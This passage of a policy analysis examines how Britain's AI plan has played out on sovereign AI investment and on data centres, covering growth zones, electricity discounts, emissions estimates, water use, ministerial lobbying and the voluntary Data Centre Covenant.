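Alexander (2026) mapped the data centre sector in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* and found that American technology giants were taking it over and that much of today's capacity sits unused.

Clifford anticipated some of this. He wanted the state to use its purchasing power to strengthen British suppliers, which is close to what the Cambridge authors say is missing. His safeguard against vendor lock-in in the public supercomputers is limited. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips and its older counterpart at Cambridge on Intel's, so the state has a choice of suppliers, but both are American. Having two suppliers protects Britain if one raises its prices, but not if the US government restricts exports.

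Clifford's claim that domestic compute would "ensure the UK's economic security" is also questionable. A data centre in Essex brings jobs and is subject to British law, but its owner still decides whom to serve and at what price, and the models running on it may belong to a company in California.

This is why recommendation 50 matters so much, because renting out land and electricity would not bring the profits and influence that UK Sovereign AI was meant to secure. The 2025 agreements with American companies fell short of that aim. DSIT signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February and OpenAI in July, and the US–UK technology deal followed in September. Clifford had urged ministers to be "the best state partner" to firms building frontier AI, so he can't disown the approach altogether. But he wanted Britain to get something lasting in return, and the state would have had no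 stake in the projects at Loughton and Cobalt Park as ministers described them.

UK Sovereign AI started slowly. In its first year it allocated public compute to researchers and start-ups, gave £8 million to OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset for drug discovery, and expanded a fellowship for AI researchers. All of this is useful, but none of it is an ownership stake in an AI company. The government planned to launch the unit's next phase in April 2026, with up to £500 million in funding and the venture capitalist James Wise as chair.

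Its recent deals seem closer to what Clifford intended. In November the unit and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips in Bristol and London, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) announced that the unit had backed Agon, a maker of autonomous defence systems, later that month. A British chip designer could in time reduce reliance on Nvidia, but neither investment gives Britain a say over a frontier model.

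Ministers have also begun to address demand for British AI. In August the government opened a £100 million contest for British start-ups with ideas for public services (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). On 2 December Narayan named the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). These measures are the best answer so far to the Cambridge criticism, although £100 million is small compared with what the state spends on technology.

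The government used stronger language around the October Budget. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said, as the chancellor, John Healey, prepared to announce more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, 2026). The package included chip design in Edinburgh and another £60 million for UK Sovereign AI. The unit now has up to £560 million, less than a tenth of the £6 billion that British AI companies raised from investors in 2025. That can help a chip start-up through its early years, but it will not pay for a British rival to OpenAI, which Clifford thought the market would not produce.

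The same package created an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits to use their models, more than three times the new money for UK Sovereign AI.

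## What are the objections to the data centres, and how has the government answered them?

The data centres at Loughton and Cobalt Park embarrassed ministers because companies had not built them. Other critics of the plan worry about how much electricity and water completed data centres will use, how that will affect the climate and bills, and whether people living nearby will benefit.

Two of the plan's recommendations deal with data centres. In recommendation 4, Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, where government would simplify planning approval and speed up the supply of "clean power". He wanted zones in places with existing energy capacity, such as former industrial towns and coastal Scotland. He begins recommendation 5 by asking government to "mitigate the sustainability and security risks of AI infrastructure", but the rest of it is mostly about security and new kinds of hardware. He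 mentions neither emissions nor water in these recommendations and sets no environmental standard for data centres. His preference for clean power and suitable sites would limit the environmental damage, but he left the rest to ministers.

### How a growth zone works

The government has designated five AI Growth Zones. Narayan (2026) listed four for Parliament in January 2026, in *AI Growth Zones*: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales and South Wales. Lanarkshire, near Glasgow, followed later that month. Each zone should be able to support more than 500 megawatts (MW) of data centres, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). The country has about 2,000 MW today, so five full zones would more than double its capacity.

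DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) set out most of the help on offer and called slow grid connections the biggest obstacle. The department promised that data centres in a zone could get priority for capacity freed up when other projects drop out of the queue for power. Network companies could also reserve capacity for a zone at a particular connection point, and developers might be able to build their own high-voltage lines. DSIT thought the package could cut the wait for power by up to five years.

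Local councils still decide most planning applications, but DSIT is paying for a national team of experts to advise them, and ministers can take over a decision. The government has told councils in England to give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, whether or not the site is in an AI Growth Zone. These rules don't apply in Scotland or Wales, so planning for three of the five zones depends on the Scottish and Welsh governments.

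There is little sign yet of faster planning. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports only one relevant permission in South Oxfordshire, Culham's district, in 2025, compared with five in 2024. But those are small numbers from one district, and DSIT announced most of the help only in November 2025.

### What the electricity discounts are worth

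DSIT plans to cut electricity costs for data centres in some zones from April 2027, by up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Cumbria has no zone yet, and the department offered no discount for Wales or Oxfordshire.

A data centre drawing a steady 100 MW uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year (100 MW times 8,760 hours). The full discount would save it about £21 million a year in Scotland and £12 million in the North East. DSIT gives the example of a 500 MW data centre saving up to £80 million. That is less than five times the Scottish figure, presumably because a real data centre does not run at full capacity all year.

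The discount exists because Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more electricity than the grid can carry to customers further south, and someone has to pay them to stop generating. A data centre nearby can use the surplus. DSIT wants to pass the saving on to the data centre's owner and says other customers will pay nothing extra. Johnston (2026) reported in *Labour must stop 'rolling out red carpet' for Big Tech* that campaigners ask why some of the world's richest companies should get cheaper power while households struggle with their bills.

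DSIT's answer works if the discount is no bigger than the saving. That may be hard to guarantee, because the surplus appears on windy days and a data centre also needs electricity on still days. The companies, for their part, complain about energy costs. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States, and OpenAI cited energy costs when it paused Stargate UK.

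### The dispute over carbon

Data centres use about 2.5% of the UK's electricity, and Clark and colleagues expect their consumption to quadruple by 2030. *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026) cites a source at the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, who said its scenarios range from 30 to 71 terawatt-hours a year by 2050. That is as much as 34 to 81 of the 100 MW data centres in the example above would use. Energy UK (2026), the energy industry's trade association, cites a projection that data centres will account for 12% of British demand by 2050. In Ireland, their share had already reached 23% by 2025.

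Critics doubt that this growth fits within Britain's carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the greenhouse gases the country can emit over five years. The government sets each budget after the independent Climate Change Committee recommends a level. The seventh budget covers 2038 to 2042 and would require emissions 87% below those of 1990.

In February 2026 Toby Perkins, who chairs the Commons Environmental Audit Committee, wrote to the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, to complain that the draft budget did not mention data centres. Miliband replied that the government's modelling included their emissions and would test "a range of trajectories" (Quinn, *MPs to Probe Environmental Impact of Data Centres*). The Climate Change Committee told the BBC that the government had not asked it for advice on data centres, but that its figures allowed for a large rise in electricity use (Global Government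 Forum, *Data centres threaten UK’s ability to meet climate targets, fear MPs*, 2026).

Perkins was right that the advice did not mention data centres by name, but Miliband could also be right that the totals cover them. The main question is whether the totals are high enough. *The Times* reported that projects enquiring about grid connections totalled about five times the capacity the government had assumed in its plans for a clean grid by 2030, though developers will never build many of them.

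The most detailed public estimates of data centre emissions come from Matikainen and Chanda (2026), in *Submission to the UK government consultation*, written at CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics. The estimates are for 2035, at three levels of capacity measured in gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW).

| Capacity in 2035 | Emissions with middle assumptions | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 GW (government estimate without supportive policies) | 8 million tonnes | 6 to 12 |
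| 10 GW (half of the projects at a mature stage) | 12 million tonnes | 9 to 19 |
| 20 GW (all of the mature projects) | 24 million tonnes | 18 to 37 |

The central estimate of 12 million tonnes is about 3% of the UK's 2024 emissions, similar to shipping's share. The highest estimate, 37 million, is about the same as aviation's emissions and would be more than a third of what the carbon budget allows for 2040. For the central estimate, the researchers assume that data centres generate about 30% of their power on site, half of it from gas, and take the rest from a grid as clean as the 2025 average. For the highest, they assume that nearly all the on-site power comes from gas and that the grid is as dirty as it was at its worst in 2025.

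These estimates are probably too high. The researchers assume that data centres run at 90% of capacity, so in their central case data centres use 79 terawatt-hours in 2035, more than NESO's highest figure for 2050. NESO's numbers imply an average of little more than half of capacity, and using that average would cut the central estimate by about two fifths. The researchers describe their calculations as stylised and intended to give an "order of magnitude". Even the lower figure would leave other sectors to offset several million tonnes of emissions a year.

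Their results also help test the government's main defence, that a cleaner grid will limit the emissions. In the central case, cutting the gas share of on-site power from 50% to 20% reduces total emissions by 3 million tonnes. This implies that on-site gas accounts for about 5 million of the 12 million tonnes and the grid for the other 7 million. A completely clean grid would therefore remove more than half of the emissions, but not those from the on-site gas turbines.

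Perkins's committee opened an inquiry into data centres at the end of February and heard from campaigners in June, but does not appear to have reported by early December. Perkins also chairs a new cross-party committee on the government's draft National Policy Statement, which would guide ministers' decisions on very large data centres. The new committee asked on 4 December for evidence on subjects including water, emissions and whether 100 MW is the right threshold, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026).

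### Waiting for power, burning gas and using water

Developers of about 140 data centre projects are seeking grid connections totalling 50 GW, which is more than Britain's recent peak demand of 45 GW. Speculative applications delay the serious ones, and they can also delay connections for car-charging stations and for factories switching from fossil fuels to electricity. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator, proposed charging data centre developers a commitment fee and requiring them to meet milestones to keep their place in the queue. These measures should shorten the queue but would not increase the power supply.

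Developers who must wait several years for a grid connection have a reason to generate their own electricity. Johnston reported that planning documents for a Buckinghamshire campus include gas turbines with up to 350 MW of capacity, and the BBC found developers considering turbines near Slough, in Bedfordshire and in Cardiff. The government says it expects data centres to use clean British power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances". Yet its October policy lets "exceptionally strategic" data centres generate power on site until the grid reaches them. Matikainen and Chanda warn that a gas plant lasts about 25 years, so a temporary plant built today could still be running after 2050.

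The argument over water lacks data. Campaigners say that some large data centres use millions of litres a day for cooling, while the government says many newer ones need far less. In July 2025 the Environment Agency said that data centres did not have to record how much water they used for cooling, so the government could not predict how much they would need. In February, a month after the plan came out, the National Engineering Policy Centre had recommended compulsory reporting of energy and water use. Clifford could have asked for this in recommendation 5 with little burden on anyone.

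### Who ministers met

On 27 October 2026 the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption published *Zoned Out*, a study of who had access to ministers and senior officials while they developed the growth zones. The group examined records of meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 and made freedom of information requests. It found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, in both cases after deciding to put a zone in the group's area. Neither ministers nor the most senior officials met any environmental groups.

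A government that wants companies to build data centres has to talk to them, and the 84% figure has no obvious benchmark, so it is less damning than it sounds. The absence of environmental groups is harder to defend. EuropeanPowell, who advised on the study, adds that all 30 organisations ministers met on AI infrastructure in the three months before DSIT's November 2025 paper were businesses. Ministers met the Trades Union Congress and research institutes about data centres, but only two working days before the plan came out.

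The official records also leave out the meetings of some important people, including Clifford, who later advised Starmer on AI. According to EuropeanPowell, he held investments in nearly 500 technology firms when the government appointed him, and it has not published a plan for managing any conflicts of interest. Anthropic hired him in August 2026 to lobby governments while he still chaired ARIA, and he later resigned from the agency. He took that job 19 months after the plan, so it does not show that he wrote the plan for an employer, but the government could have answered the question about his investments by publishing how it handled them.

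The study also found that the North East zone's £20 billion of investment was hypothetical. According to EuropeanPowell's account of the study, ten large data centres there already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone, and nobody planned any more. If so, the designation may have sped up the projects, but it did not bring them to the region.

The government does not appear to have replied directly to *Zoned Out*. When an MP asked about the environment in February, the AI minister pointed to existing planning rules and to the AI Energy Council, through which the government works with industry, regulators and the energy system (Narayan (2026), in *Data Centres*). Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services sit on the council. DSIT confirmed that it had invited no environmental group. The council's sustainability working group had met only once by July 2026.

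### Local opposition and the promise of jobs

Many of the fiercest disputes concern sites outside the five zones. Residents are fighting a huge data centre near Auchtertool in Fife, and campaigners have criticised one in Elsham, Lincolnshire, that would use a gigawatt of power. Planning documents for Google's proposed site in Essex suggest it could emit more than half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Dropping Clifford's zones would not stop these projects, and the zones could help if they drew developers to places with spare wind power. But he also asked for ways to speed up data centre development generally, and the government's planning changes make it harder for councils to refuse data centres anywhere in England.

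Two campaign groups argued that nobody had properly considered the electricity demand of a data centre planned for the western edge of London. In January 2026 the government accepted that it had been wrong to grant planning permission for the site, and told the High Court that the permission should be quashed.

The government has mostly answered local people by promising jobs. It promised 5,000 in the North East, but DSIT admitted to the campaign group Foxglove that the developer had supplied the estimate. The department then reused it for South Wales and scaled it down for Lanarkshire, EuropeanPowell reports. According to Clark and colleagues, the £10 billion campus in Blyth, Northumberland, would have 400 permanent, full-time jobs, or one for every £25 million spent. Construction would employ more people, but only temporarily.

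Local taxes could be worth more. English councils will keep all the growth in business rates in their zones for 25 years, which DSIT expects to bring in £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site.

### No moratorium, but a covenant

Burnham told MPs in September 2026 that he understood the concerns but "won't go as far as a moratorium", arguing that data centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). A week later the government also rejected a petition for a pause, which has more than 32,000 signatures (Cottle-Hunkin, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*). The petition would exempt the growth zones, on the grounds that projects elsewhere may escape government scrutiny. Spotlight on Corruption wants to pause new zones as well until the government sets strict criteria.

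HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the Budget on 28 October, sets five tests covering energy bills, local communities, the environment, jobs and national security. The tests are voluntary for most data centres, but "strategic" ones must pass them to get extra help with planning and the grid. The developer has to agree a plan with local people for substantial investment in things like parks and transport, and publish its energy use, water use and emissions every year. New buildings should use no more than 30 units of electricity on cooling and other overheads for every 100 used by the computers.

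These tests fill some of the gaps Clifford left, especially on water. But they set no limit on total emissions, and an efficient data centre can still be enormous. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland called the covenant "completely lacking in teeth". That is a little harsh, because the government can withhold help with grid connections, which developers badly want. It has much less leverage over a company that already has its connection and planning permission. Denmark has gone further and is moving data centres to the back of the queue for power.
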